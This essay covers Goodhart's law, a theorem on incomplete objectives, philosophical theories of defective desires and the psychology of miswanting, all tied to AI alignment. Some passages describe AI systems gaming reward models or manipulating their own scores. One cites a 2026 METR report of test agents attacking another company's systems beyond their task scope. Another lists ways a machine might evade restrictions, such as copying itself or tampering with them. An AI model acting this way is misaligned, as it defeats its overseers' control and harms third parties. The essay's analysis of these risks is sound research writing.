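Height is an imperfect guide to skill, so the tallest applicant is probably not the best one. This problem, called regressional Goodhart, is fairly mild. If each applicant's score is their true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, an applicant who scores ten points above average will, on average, be only five points better than average. The coach will be disappointed but will still have a better team than one picked at random. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows the statistics can correct for the error in advance.

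Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary adults, taller players may be better, but a coach who searched the whole world for the tallest people might end up with people whose height comes from an illness and who can barely run. This is harder to foresee because the relationship can change sharply at a point nobody has reached before. The farmer who wanted more rain had this kind of problem.

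In causal Goodhart, changing the measure does not advance the goal. A coach who gives players thicker soles makes them taller but no better at basketball. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how the same thing could happen in training a language model. Developers often use a reward model in place of human judgement. If informative answers also tend to be long, the reward model may learn to score answers partly by their length. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

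Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with a stake in the measure, such as an applicant who has heard about the coach's rule and puts lifts in his shoes. An AI system could similarly manipulate its own scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says the models it studied in 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and that its results may not hold once stronger models can use them.

Optimising a bad measure can be useless, or it can be worse than doing nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) traces the difference to the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, using the formula *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare and Goodhart's law is weak. If they follow a power law, very large ones are much more common.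 When this tail of large discrepancies is thicker than the tail of the goal itself, higher scores go with *worse* results among the top-scoring options. For example, if the coach's assistant sometimes misplaced a decimal point, a few applicants would be recorded as nineteen metres tall, and these errors would fill the top of the list.

### When an omission becomes ruinous

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about objectives that leave something out. Like Russell, they treat Midas's wish as incomplete. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

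Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little more and spend the freed resources on something the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a catastrophe, since the lowest possible level may be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is not. The first is that, for any level of true value, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. In loose terms, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, then for any level of true value, however low, the robot will eventually bring the person down to it or below. This happens with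 every incomplete objective that increases with the attributes it mentions, whatever method the robot uses to pursue it. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without ruining the person.

In a similar small example, a person splits ten units between money, *m*, and safety, *s*, and the true value of a split to them is ln *m* + ln *s*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly as a quantity grows and falls without limit as it approaches zero. The person starts with two units of money and eight of safety, and tells an optimiser to increase *m*.

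| Money *m* (the objective) | Safety *s* | True value, ln *m* + ln *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Until the split is even, the optimiser does what the person hoped. After that, each extra unit of money adds less value than the safety lost to get it. The last step in the table lowers the true value by about 2.29 but raises the objective by only 0.09, less than one per cent, so someone watching only *m* would hardly notice a change.

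The example also shows why the theorem needs its conditions. If a law prevented safety from falling below one unit, the optimiser would stop at nine units of money and one of safety. The true value there is 2.20, so the omission would cost the person about one point compared with the best split. If the true value were simply *m* + *s*, every split would be worth ten and forgetting about safety would cost nothing. The serious harm comes from the fact that each extra unit of something is worth less to a person who already has plenty of it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a strong form of this pattern, together with some technical assumptions, is enough for compactness. (The example departs from their model in one respect, because they assume a true value for every state and ln *s* has none when *s* is zero.)

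Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that better execution can remove the problem. One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything the objective does not mention. In the example, this would leave the robot with nothing to do, since all ten units are already in use, but it would help a person who had resources to spare. They admit that this is hard in practice, because the set of things the robot must not affect is large and unknown.

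The other remedy is to let the person revise the objective along the way. When they have two units of money and eight of safety, a little more money is worth four times as much to them as the same amount of extra safety, so "more money" is a good instruction. At five units of each, a little more of either is worth the same, and the person should stop the robot. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state available, judged by the person's true value.

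It is harder to say how much harm a real system would do. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the far more drastic hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a mathematical model would need before it could help anyone decide. The model could not treat concepts such as "happy" or "human" as already defined, because part of the danger is that they are hard to define. It would also have to allow at least one way around restrictions on the machine, such as acting through other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something its designers had not foreseen. The example above meets neither requirement, since it treats money and safety as already defined and gives the optimiser no way around the rules. It explains how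 an omission can become ruinous, but it is no basis for predicting that one will.

### When the safety is someone else's

Suppose instead that *s* is a stranger's safety, and that the person making the request gives it no weight. The optimiser moves through the same splits as before and leaves the stranger with a hundredth of a unit of safety. But the true value to the person is now just ln *m*, which rises at every step, so the result is what they wanted. The theorem no longer applies, because it concerns objectives that omit something the person values, and "increase *m*" omits nothing they value.

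An observer who saw only the final split could not tell whether the person had forgotten their own safety or did not care about somebody else's. The two cases differ only in what the person truly values, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take as given. Their mathematics measures how far an outcome falls short of what the person wants, but not whether what the person wants is good. Goodhart's law has the same limit, since each of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms compares a measure with a goal that is also taken as given.

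The remedies do not help the stranger either. A person who reviewed the robot's progress every day would see more money each time and have no reason to step in. Caring slightly about the stranger's safety would make little difference. If the person gave it a hundredth of the weight they gave to money, the split they judged best would still leave the stranger with only about 0.1 units.

If a stranger's safety belongs in the true value whatever the person thinks, then "true value" means what the person ought to want rather than what they do want. Yudkowsky's genie applies the same standard when it does what a person *should* wish for. Someone who defends the faulty-execution view in this way has accepted that the person's own desires were not good enough.

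### Misreading a request and disregarding it

A system can fail to carry out an intention because it misunderstood the intention, or because it understood and pursued something else. Suppose a boy's parents tell him to be home by midnight, and he comes in at five to twelve and goes out again at five past. A clearer instruction would help a child who was confused about what his parents meant, but this boy understood them and would need a different motive.

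Some systems can neither misread nor disregard what people mean, because they have no representation of it. The Outcome Pump and the boat-racing program that went in circles are examples. Wiener and Russell worried mainly about machines like these.

When today's leading AI systems fail in more worrying ways on ordinary requests, it is usually a better explanation that they understood the intention and didn't pursue it than that they misread it. A current chatbot can readily explain why blowing up a building is a bad way to rescue someone inside it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody involved had asked them to. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents joined the attack despite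 recognising that it was out of scope for their tasks.

Yudkowsky's 2024 note describes the possibility of a machine that can predict what people value without wanting it. One way this could happen is through Goodhart's law. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding measured success, and a measure can differ from what the developers intended. A system might learn to pursue the measure even though it knows what the measure was for. The result could then be terrible even if a request was worded perfectly.

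Harm of this kind is not evidence against the desires of the people who made the request, because the system was not acting on those desires. A critic could still blame the developers for wanting to run powerful agents before they knew how to control them, but that is a different desire. As systems get better at understanding people, fewer bad results will be due to misreading. If developers can also get the systems to act on that understanding, more of the remaining bad results will come from a false belief behind the request, bad luck, or the desire itself.

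## Desires whose satisfaction harms the person who has them

A person can get exactly what they wanted, harm nobody else, and still end up worse off. Philosophers call a desire defective if its satisfaction seems bad for the person who has it. Such desires matter to the flawed-desire view because they might show that ordinary people's wishes for their own lives are flawed, not only the wishes of dictators and vengeful fathers.

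Whether satisfying a desire can harm the person who has it depends partly on what it means for a life to go well. According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a simple version in which satisfying a desire is good for a person in proportion to its strength, frustrating it is bad for them in the same proportion, and the well-being in a life is the sum of these goods and bads.

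The theory counts what people actually want, not what they would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. It counts only what they want for its own sake. They must also still want the thing while they have it, which Heathwood calls concurrence. Someone who wants fame today but gets it tomorrow, after losing interest, gains nothing.

### Seven kinds of allegedly defective desire

Critics object that people plainly want things that are bad for them. Heathwood collects seven kinds of example:

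- *Ill-informed desires.* A thirsty man wants to drink from a river and does not know that it is polluted.
- *Irrational desires.* Someone knows that a dentist needs to drill their tooth, and that staying away will be worse in the long run, but still wants to stay away.
- *Base desires.* In a case adapted from the philosopher G. E. Moore, people want nothing so much as constant sex with animals, and get it. In another, from Fred Feldman, a terrorist who hates children devotes his life to making them suffer, and succeeds.
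- *Poorly cultivated desires.* Someone prefers piped background music to Mozart and mashed potatoes to fine cooking.
- *Pointless desires.* The standard example, originally John Rawls's, is the contented grass-counter.
- *Artificially aroused desires.* After a night of television advertising, an insomniac wants nothing more than a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair.
- *The desire to be badly off.* A man who feels guilty about past crimes takes an arduous, boring job to punish himself, and it makes him miserable.

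If even one of these people gains nothing by getting what they want, the simple theory is false.

### Heathwood's defence

Heathwood answers that something can be bad for a person in itself, or bad for them overall because of what it leads to or prevents. Suppose the thirsty man's desire for a drink has a strength of 5, and the illness will frustrate other desires with a combined strength of 30. If he drinks, his total is 5 − 30 = −25. If he stays thirsty, it is −5. The theory therefore implies, as its critics believe, that he should not drink, although quenching his thirst would be good for him taken alone.

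To test that addition, Heathwood compares two lives that end a few minutes after the man reaches the river, before any sickness could begin. The life in which he has drunk seems better than the one in which he is still thirsty. Likewise, someone who was going to die straight after the dentist appointment would do better to skip it and spend the time on something they enjoyed. And if the man wants to drink from this particular river only as a means of ending his thirst, the theory does not count that desire.

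A taste for piped music can be bad overall because people tire of it, and because those who learn to love Mozart want his music more intensely and so get more from hearing it. An insomniac who buys something because advertisers made him want it may lose interest as soon as it arrives, or may have spent money he needed for other things. If he can afford it and is still glad to have it, Heathwood says that it did benefit him, even though advertising caused the desire. Some critics would insist that he did not "really" want it. Heathwood can make sense of this only if it means that the desire conflicts with many of the man's other desires, which would again make it bad overall.

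Base and pointless desires need a different answer, because satisfying them may not frustrate the person's other desires. Heathwood says that well-being is only one of the scales on which people judge a life, along with others such as virtue, dignity and achievement. The terrorist's life is appalling, but he is well off, and Heathwood thinks this is partly why the case is so infuriating. Anyone who denied that he is well off would have trouble explaining why the case seems unjust. The grass-counter achieves nothing excellent, but taking him away from his lawns would probably harm him.

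The desire to be badly off is the strangest case. The guilty man is bored at work, and to be bored is to want to be doing something else, so his working day is full of frustrated desires. His one satisfied desire is to be badly off. Its satisfaction must count for less than the frustrations, because otherwise he would not be badly off and the desire would not be satisfied. Heathwood concludes that satisfying this desire is good in itself but always comes with a net loss.

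His arithmetic then leads to a paradox. Suppose a man has two frustrated desires, each of strength 3, which give him a total of −6. He also wants, with a strength of 10, his total to be negative. It is negative, so this desire is satisfied, which raises the total to 4. But now the total is positive, so the desire is frustrated and the total falls to −16. That is negative, so the desire is satisfied again, the total returns to 4, and it never settles. Heathwood replies that similar puzzles arise without any theory of well-being. If a person's only desire is that none of their desires be satisfied, it is satisfied if and only if it is not. He does not offer a solution.

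The defence is convincing for ill-informed and irrational desires, so the flawed-desire view is hard to apply to them. There was nothing wrong with wanting a drink. But the defence barely weakens the flawed-desire view in the terrorist's case, because his desire can be thoroughly bad without being bad for him.

### Where the defence may fail

*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* argues against the simple theory with everyday examples, setting aside people who want to eat razor blades because there is no good evidence that they exist. Some people want money or fame for its own sake, and some racists want the people they hate to suffer. The paper argues that getting these things does not seem good in itself for anyone. It therefore favours a hybrid theory, on which a thing benefits a person only if they want it, or want the kind of good it belongs to, and it is in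 fact a worthwhile kind of thing, such as friendship, health or accomplishment.

The hybrid theory also implies that health is no part of a person's well-being if they have no desire for it, an awkward result that gives the paper its title. Heathwood could also treat the lover of money as he treats the terrorist, and say that such a life is bad by standards other than well-being. The disagreement is about whether "good for him" means anything beyond getting and enjoying what he wants, and examples alone are unlikely to settle it.

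In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) raises a problem that seems harder for Heathwood. Some conduct changes what people want, so that they come to desire a lesser good more than a greater one. Sidgwick says that a man who never wakes from this condition lives "the life of a contented pig", when he might have been something better. Suppose a man takes up drinking and gradually stops caring about his friends, his work and everything else. He feels no regret, and has fewer desires left for the drink to frustrate. Heathwood can say that the drink harmed him only if his total would have been higher without it. If his desire for drink is strong enough and the supply is reliable, it might not have been. Many people would still say that the drink had harmed him, but to justify this they need some standard besides his present desires.

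### Doing something and being attracted to it

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an addiction for which adding up satisfied desires gives an even odder result. He offers to inject you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. Every morning afterwards, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will supply it before the lack of it begins to hurt. The rest of your life will go on as before. You would satisfy a strong desire every day, so the simple theory seems to imply that he has done you a favour.

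Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to get, and wants most whatever they would choose first. In the other sense, they want what genuinely attracts them and what they look forward to with some enthusiasm. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who longs for a country walk after a morning's work but spends the afternoon with a depressed friend instead. In the behavioural sense, Gosling most wanted to visit his friend, even though the visit did not appeal to him at all and the walk did.

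Heathwood argues that only attraction, not behavioural desire, bears on well-being. Parfit's addict seems to take the drug without any enthusiasm, like the man in Warren Quinn's example who is simply disposed to turn on every radio he sees. Neither gains anything from getting what he is driven to get. The distinction also explains why giving up smoking can be an ordeal. A smoker who resists his cravings for a month does what he most wants, in the behavioural sense, throughout. The month is still bad for him because he is attracted to smoking the whole time, and if he then dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm, he never benefits from having quit.

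Some philosophers and many economists prefer the behavioural sense because choices are easier to measure than feelings. Heathwood replies that ease of measurement doesn't make a theory of well-being true. If he is right, the fact that someone acted on a preference is only weak evidence that satisfying it benefits them. Someone who looked only at the smoker's choices, for example, would wrongly conclude that his month was going very well.

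The restriction leaves one uncomfortable result. Heathwood says the injection would benefit the addict if it did attract him and had no bad effects, even if he wished he were not addicted. Heathwood compares this to introducing someone to a new food or hobby that they come to love.

### Wanting not to want

Other philosophers give that wish more weight. The best-known account is Harry Frankfurt's, from 1971. Sider defines its terms in a teaching handout, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act.

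Addicts who crave the same drug can therefore differ in how they regard the craving. An unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, but his craving moves him instead. According to course notes from Pomona College, his will is not free because it "is not the will that he wants to have". A willing addict is content with his craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for someone who does not care which desire moves him.

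Second-order desires let a critic judge a person's desires by that person's own standard, which was not possible with the contented drinker. The unwilling addict already wants to be rid of his craving. But the person's standard is not always good. A girl whose family has taught her that novels are sinful may want to be rid of her love of reading, and most people would think it better that she keep it. Heathwood gives second-order desires no special authority and counts them alongside all other desires.

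### Dead Sea apples

Some desires disappoint people without any compulsion or inner conflict. Sidgwick compares things that people want only until they have them to the Dead Sea apple, a fruit that supposedly looks attractive on the tree but turns to smoke or ashes when someone picks it or bites into it. He distinguishes this disappointment, in which the thing itself is worse than expected, from harm that comes from side effects. A man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him may enjoy it as much as he expected. Sidgwick says that such a man foresees the bad effects but does not "fore-feel" them, so they have too little influence on what he wants now.

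Sidgwick's remedy is to identify a person's good with what they would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Heathwood thinks the simple theory does not need this remedy. If a person no longer wants something when they get it, then by the rule of concurrence no desire was satisfied, which explains why they gained nothing.

The rule works less well when the wanting continues. Someone can eat a whole bag of stale crisps, wanting each handful and enjoying none of them. Mariqueo-Russell (2019), in *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires*, also prefers to do without concurrence, because it brings other commitments that a desire theorist may not want. He imagines a man who adds what he thinks is sugar to his coffee, takes a sip and finds it was salt. The disgust is immediate, so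 unlike in the river example, there is no pleasant interval in which the drink does him some good.

Mariqueo-Russell answers that most desires have several parts. The man wanted to drink coffee and for it to taste good, and he got only the first. This resembles the case of Millie, who wanted milk but had no desire that spoiled milk would satisfy. The answer explains the coffee case well, since the man would have turned down salted coffee if anyone had asked him. It is less convincing for someone who spends twenty years trying to become a judge, dismisses every warning that the work is dull, and is bored from the first week. A theorist can always add "and to enjoy it" to the description of the desire afterwards, but then no disappointment could count against a desire. In *Dead Sea Apples and Desire-Fulfillment Welfare Theories* (2011), William Lauinger accepts that people in such cases get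 what they wanted, and argues that this is a reason to reject desire theories of well-being altogether, including those that use idealised desires.

### Predicting one's own feelings

How often people want things that disappoint them once they get them is a question for psychology. In *Miswanting* (2000), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson point out that wanting something usually involves predicting that one will like it. They call it "miswanting" when the prediction is wrong.

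Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, asked students in a university housing lottery to predict how happy they would be one and two years later if they were assigned to a desirable or an undesirable house. The students expected the house to make a large difference, but those in desirable and undesirable houses later reported being almost equally happy. Their predictions had given too much weight to location and physical features, which differed a lot between houses, and too little to social life, which differed less. Because houses were assigned by chance, the result is unlikely to reflect differences between the students in each house.

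In an earlier set of studies, *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure, a permanent academic post. The professors expected to be much less happy if they were denied it. But former assistant professors who had been through the decision in the previous five years reported similar levels of happiness whether or not they had received tenure. This is weaker evidence, because different people made the predictions and reported their feelings afterwards.

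Later work suggests that part of the error lies in the questions. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine and colleagues argued that people asked how happy they will be after an event tend to predict how they will feel *about* it. Researchers later ask them how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. In studies of an election and an exam grade, participants accurately predicted their feelings about the event but overestimated its effect on their feelings in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias persists when researchers word their questions carefully, and the two groups did not reach agreement.

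Even if Levine and colleagues are right, the overestimate of general happiness still matters for what people want. A student who longs for a particular house probably cares about more than how she will feel when she thinks about it. If she expects it to make her life much happier, she has miswanted it. But her desire for a happy life is still good, and she still has most of her reason for wanting the house. At worst, she slightly overvalues it as a means to a good end.

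### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting and liking can differ in a way that better predictions would not fix. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and his experiments use these reactions as a sign of whether an animal likes what it tastes. In 1989, Berridge, Venier and Robinson destroyed most of the cells in rats' brains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding, but they still showed the normal signs of liking sugar water when the researchers put it in their mouths.

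Wanting can also increase without any increase in liking. Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual in the gaps between brain cells. The mice learned to run to a sweet reward in fewer trials than ordinary mice, paused less often and were harder to distract, but they showed no more signs of liking the sweet taste than ordinary mice did. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson think something similar happens in human addiction, where drugs make the brain's wanting system more sensitive, so cravings can grow while enjoyment stays the same or shrinks.

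Facial reactions measure pleasure only indirectly, and a mouse running towards sugar is very different from a person planning a career. Berridge himself separates this kind of wanting, a pull that cues such as the sight of a drink can trigger, from wanting based on a considered belief that something would be good. But if human cravings work in a similar way, they are a problem for Heathwood's distinction. A craving is hardly a dispassionate disposition to act, and he counts the smoker's craving as genuine attraction. Yet it might persist at full strength while the smoker gets no enjoyment from the cigarette. Heathwood would then have to say either that the cigarette benefits the smoker anyway or that the craving was never genuine attraction.

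### When people choose something other than happiness

People whose choice makes them less happy may have expected that and chosen it for another reason, so their disappointment doesn't necessarily show that something went wrong. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, tested this by asking about 2,700 people which option in a hypothetical choice would make them happier and which they would choose. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six.

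The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time on average, though the figure varied widely between situations and ways of asking about happiness. Social status, a sense of purpose, control over one's life and the happiness of one's family helped to explain the choices that didn't match predicted happiness.

Most people say they would choose what they expect to make them happier, which supports Gilbert and Wilson's claim that wanting involves predicting. The remaining 17 per cent are harder to classify. A woman who takes a harder job because it seems more worthwhile, and is less happy, as she expected, has not miswanted anything. Someone who gives up sleep for status may have made a worse choice, but a researcher who measured only the loss of happiness could not distinguish the two cases. The choices were also hypothetical, so they show only what people think they would do.

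### Lottery winners

Moralists since Ovid have favoured money as their example of a desire that disappoints when satisfied, and for decades they could cite psychology in support. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in Illinois. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and a comparison group of 22 people rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast. With so few people, though, the study could have missed a real benefit.

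A much larger Swedish study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), found that winners of large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing. The researchers surveyed more than 3,000 players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and published their analysis plan before they looked at the results. The gain lasted for more than a decade and showed no sign of fading. Winners' greater satisfaction with their finances seems to explain much of it.

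The gain in life satisfaction was small, about 0.04 of a standard deviation for each $100,000 won, and the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Life satisfaction is a judgement about how one's life is going, while happiness is closer to how one feels, so the winners may have thought better of their lives without feeling much different from day to day. The study did not record what they had hoped for when they entered the lottery. Some may have expected a far larger gain than they got. They would then have been right to want the money, but would have miswanted it slightly.

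### Bad desires or bad information?

As with Midas, it helps to ask whether a warning would have changed what the person wanted. A warning would have stopped the thirsty man at the river and the man with the salted coffee, and it would probably have made the students care less about where they lived. Their desires for a drink, a pleasant taste and a happy life were all sound. These cases fit the faulty-execution view and are probably the most common.

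The patient who avoids the dentist and Sidgwick's champagne drinker both already know that satisfying their desire will harm them. They lack a vivid sense of that harm, which a reminder at the right moment might supply. Calling this bad information too would stretch the term, because they have the facts. A desire that is unaffected by facts the person knows well is itself faulty, even if it aims at something as reasonable as avoiding pain.

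Information helps the unwilling addict least. He already knows what the drug does and would be glad to lose the craving, and if Berridge is right, the craving does not depend on expecting pleasure. The flawed-desire view is right that his craving is bad, but it is bad by the standard of other things he wants, so the case does not show that his desires as a whole are bad. The contented drinker no longer has other desires that count against his drinking. To call his desire bad, a critic has to claim that some lives are better for people than others regardless of what they want, and none of the experiments can establish that.

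The guilty man's case is different, because a fuller description of the job would only make him keener to take it. Spelling out his wish in more detail could not remove the misery without removing the wish. He may mistakenly believe that suffering will make up for his crimes. If he is right, or does not care whether it will, then he wants the harm.

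## Desires whose satisfaction harms others

A man who takes a miserable job to punish himself seems to want something he knows is bad. Plato's Socrates denies that anyone wants what they know is bad. If Socrates is right, even a murderer wants something good and is only mistaken about how to get it, so the flawed-desire view is wrong about the people whose desires look worst.

### Does anyone want what is bad?

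In Plato's *Meno* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924), a young aristocrat called Meno says that some people desire bad things while knowing that they are bad. Socrates argues against him in four steps:

1. A person who desires something bad either takes it for something good or knows that it is bad.
2. People who take it for something good are really desiring the good.
3. People who know that it is bad know that it will harm them, and people are miserable in proportion to the harm they suffer.
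4. Nobody wishes to be miserable.

Meno accepts the conclusion that nobody desires what is bad. He could have objected to the fourth step, since the guilty man does wish to be miserable. The third step has a more serious gap, because it covers only harm to the person who gets the bad thing. Oedipus expected his curse to harm his sons, so he could have agreed with every step and cursed them anyway.

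In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, says that orators and despots have great power because they can kill, rob or banish anyone they like. Socrates answers that they do whatever they think best but practically nothing that they wish to do. He argues that when people do one thing for the sake of another, they want only the second. A patient who swallows a foul medicine wants health, and a despot who kills a rival wants the benefit he expects from the death. If the death turns out to be bad for him, he has done what he thought best but failed to get what he wanted.

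This leaves open what to say about a despot who kills his rival and prospers. For that case, Socrates needs the further claim that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it. He defends this claim later in the dialogue, but anyone who doubts it will think some despots got what they wanted.

### A good desire and a bad belief

Plato's thesis that everybody always wants the good is the strongest form of the faulty-execution view. Defenders of that view usually have to look in each case for something good the person wanted. If Plato is right, they don't need to, because every bad result must come from a mistake. The remedy is then teaching, and Hauptli (2023) says in the lecture notes *Supplement to Selection From Plato's Meno 77c-78b* that someone who believes bad things to be good simply needs education or training.

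On this thesis, the desire is blameless only because the fault lies in Theseus's beliefs. He believed that Hippolytus was guilty and that a guilty son ought to die. Evidence could correct the first belief, but the second is a value judgement, and a man who sincerely acts on it seems little different from a man who wants guilty sons dead. If such a judgement counts as a mistake in execution, blaming the execution differs from blaming the desire in little more than wording.

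A despot's order to kill calls for the same precautions whether it comes from a bad desire or from a good desire and a terrible idea of what is good, because a servant who obeys it does the same damage either way. Telling the servant to pursue the good that the despot "really" wants would be safer only if the servant already knew what that was, since the despot could not teach him.

### The guise of the good

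Later philosophers defended a weaker thesis called the guise of the good. On this view, to desire something is to see it as good in some respect, though not necessarily good overall or morally good. Thomas Aquinas held a version of it in the thirteenth century. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. Unless he can say what is desirable about having it, such as a use or a pleasure, nobody will understand what he means by wanting it.

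Augustine gives the most famous counterexample in his *Confessions* (around 400). When he was sixteen, he and some friends stripped a pear tree near his family's vineyard one night. He had better pears at home, and the boys threw most of the fruit to pigs. He says he loved the wrongdoing itself, but he still looks for something that attracted him to it. He suggests that breaking a rule and getting away with it gave him a false taste of God's freedom, and he is sure he would not have done it alone. Freedom and company are both good things, so a defender of the thesis can accept his whole account.

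That defence succeeds by making the thesis very easy to satisfy. A boy who steals for the thrill sees something good in stealing, and a torturer who enjoys his work sees something good in torture. Even if people always see something good in what they desire, it doesn't follow that any particular desire is a good one to have.

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker argues that what people value often differs from what attracts them. He describes a politician who once cared a great deal about suffering people in other countries and now wants only a comfortable life for himself and his family. The politician still thinks it would be good to help those people, but he has stopped caring, as people do when tired, apathetic or in despair. Stocker also thinks that someone who hates another person can find an act attractive because it harms that person.

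The politician's case is consistent with the guise of the good, since he presumably sees something good in his family's comfort. But Plato's remedy of teaching people what is bad cannot cure him, because he already believes that suffering is bad.

David Velleman attacks the thesis more directly in *The Guise of the Good* (1992). Many philosophers have assumed that desiring something means regarding it as good, just as believing something means regarding it as true. Velleman replies that a person who desires something only has to regard it as attainable. This explains why people can wish the past had been different but cannot want to change it. It also leaves open the possibility of wanting something because it is bad. His example is Satan, who in Milton's *Paradise Lost* says "Evil, be thou my good". Anscombe reads the line as showing that Satan sees something good in evil. Velleman thinks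 this would make him a rather sappy Satan, who loves the good as he understands it, like everybody else.

Philosophers have not settled whether Velleman is right that some people want harm without seeing anything good in it. The flawed-desire view can hold either way, because people who do see something good in harm hurt their victims just as much.

### Malice

A malicious person wants someone else's suffering or loss for its own sake. Gabriel observes that people sometimes want to see others fail in painful ways. He doubts that more information would help, because on David Hume's account of reason, a fully informed and rational person could have any aim. Stating the desire in more detail would not help either, because removing the harm would leave nothing to satisfy.

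Malice may not be rare in ordinary life. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald describe an experiment in which participants could give up some of their own money to destroy some of each other's. Most of them did. They tended to destroy more of the money of those who had the most, so some may have been trying to correct a distribution they thought unfair. Topping up the poorer players instead would have satisfied participants who wanted fairness just as well, but disappointed any who wanted the rich players to lose. The choices alone do not show how many participants had each motive.

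### Indifference

Much of the harm that people do to each other and to animals involves no malice. They want something harmless in itself and give little or no weight to how getting it affects others. Brian Kateman's argument about animal farming concerns such desires. He points out in the Los Angeles Times that the United States alone keeps billions of animals in captivity and denies them basic physical and psychological needs. Hardly anyone who buys eggs wants hens to suffer, but the hens' suffering is a side effect of producing eggs cheaply.

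Kateman says an obedient AI would make this treatment more efficient and leave "fewer opportunities for sympathetic humans to step in" when something particularly horrifying happened. Human workers may refuse an order, complain to an inspector or quit. This makes them worse at carrying out their employer's wishes, but it also gives the animals some protection. A perfectly obedient machine would remove that protection even if nobody's desires changed.

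One objection is that people do not want factory farming, because most say they oppose cruelty to animals. There is good evidence that they say this. In 2008, about 63 per cent of California's voters supported a law requiring farms to give hens, pregnant pigs and calves enough room to turn around. At the time, nearly all the eggs Americans bought came from caged hens. In a 2017 survey of American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals, 49 per cent supported a ban on factory farming, and three quarters said they usually bought products from animals treated humanely. Many of them must have been wrong, since factory farms raise most American livestock.

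These figures fit several explanations. Some shoppers may falsely believe that their eggs come from contented hens, in which case the problem may be their information rather than their desires. Others may know how the hens live but think that one person's shopping makes no difference, whereas a law changes what every farm does. They can vote against cages and go on buying the cheapest eggs without contradiction. Others may sincerely dislike cruelty but mind it less than paying a little more. As in the example of money and safety, an optimiser will leave very little for anyone whose interests carry so little weight.

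Nearly everyone would accept the longer wording "cheap eggs, without cruelty", so asking about it tells us almost nothing. Asking how much extra they would pay would be more informative. Someone who would pay double has left a condition out of a hasty request, while someone who would pay nothing extra has stated their desire quite accurately.

Even then, the desire for an omelette is fine. The problem is that another desire is missing or too weak to affect the result. The flawed-desire view therefore needs a small correction for cases of indifference, where the fault lies in what a person cares about as a whole rather than in any single desire.

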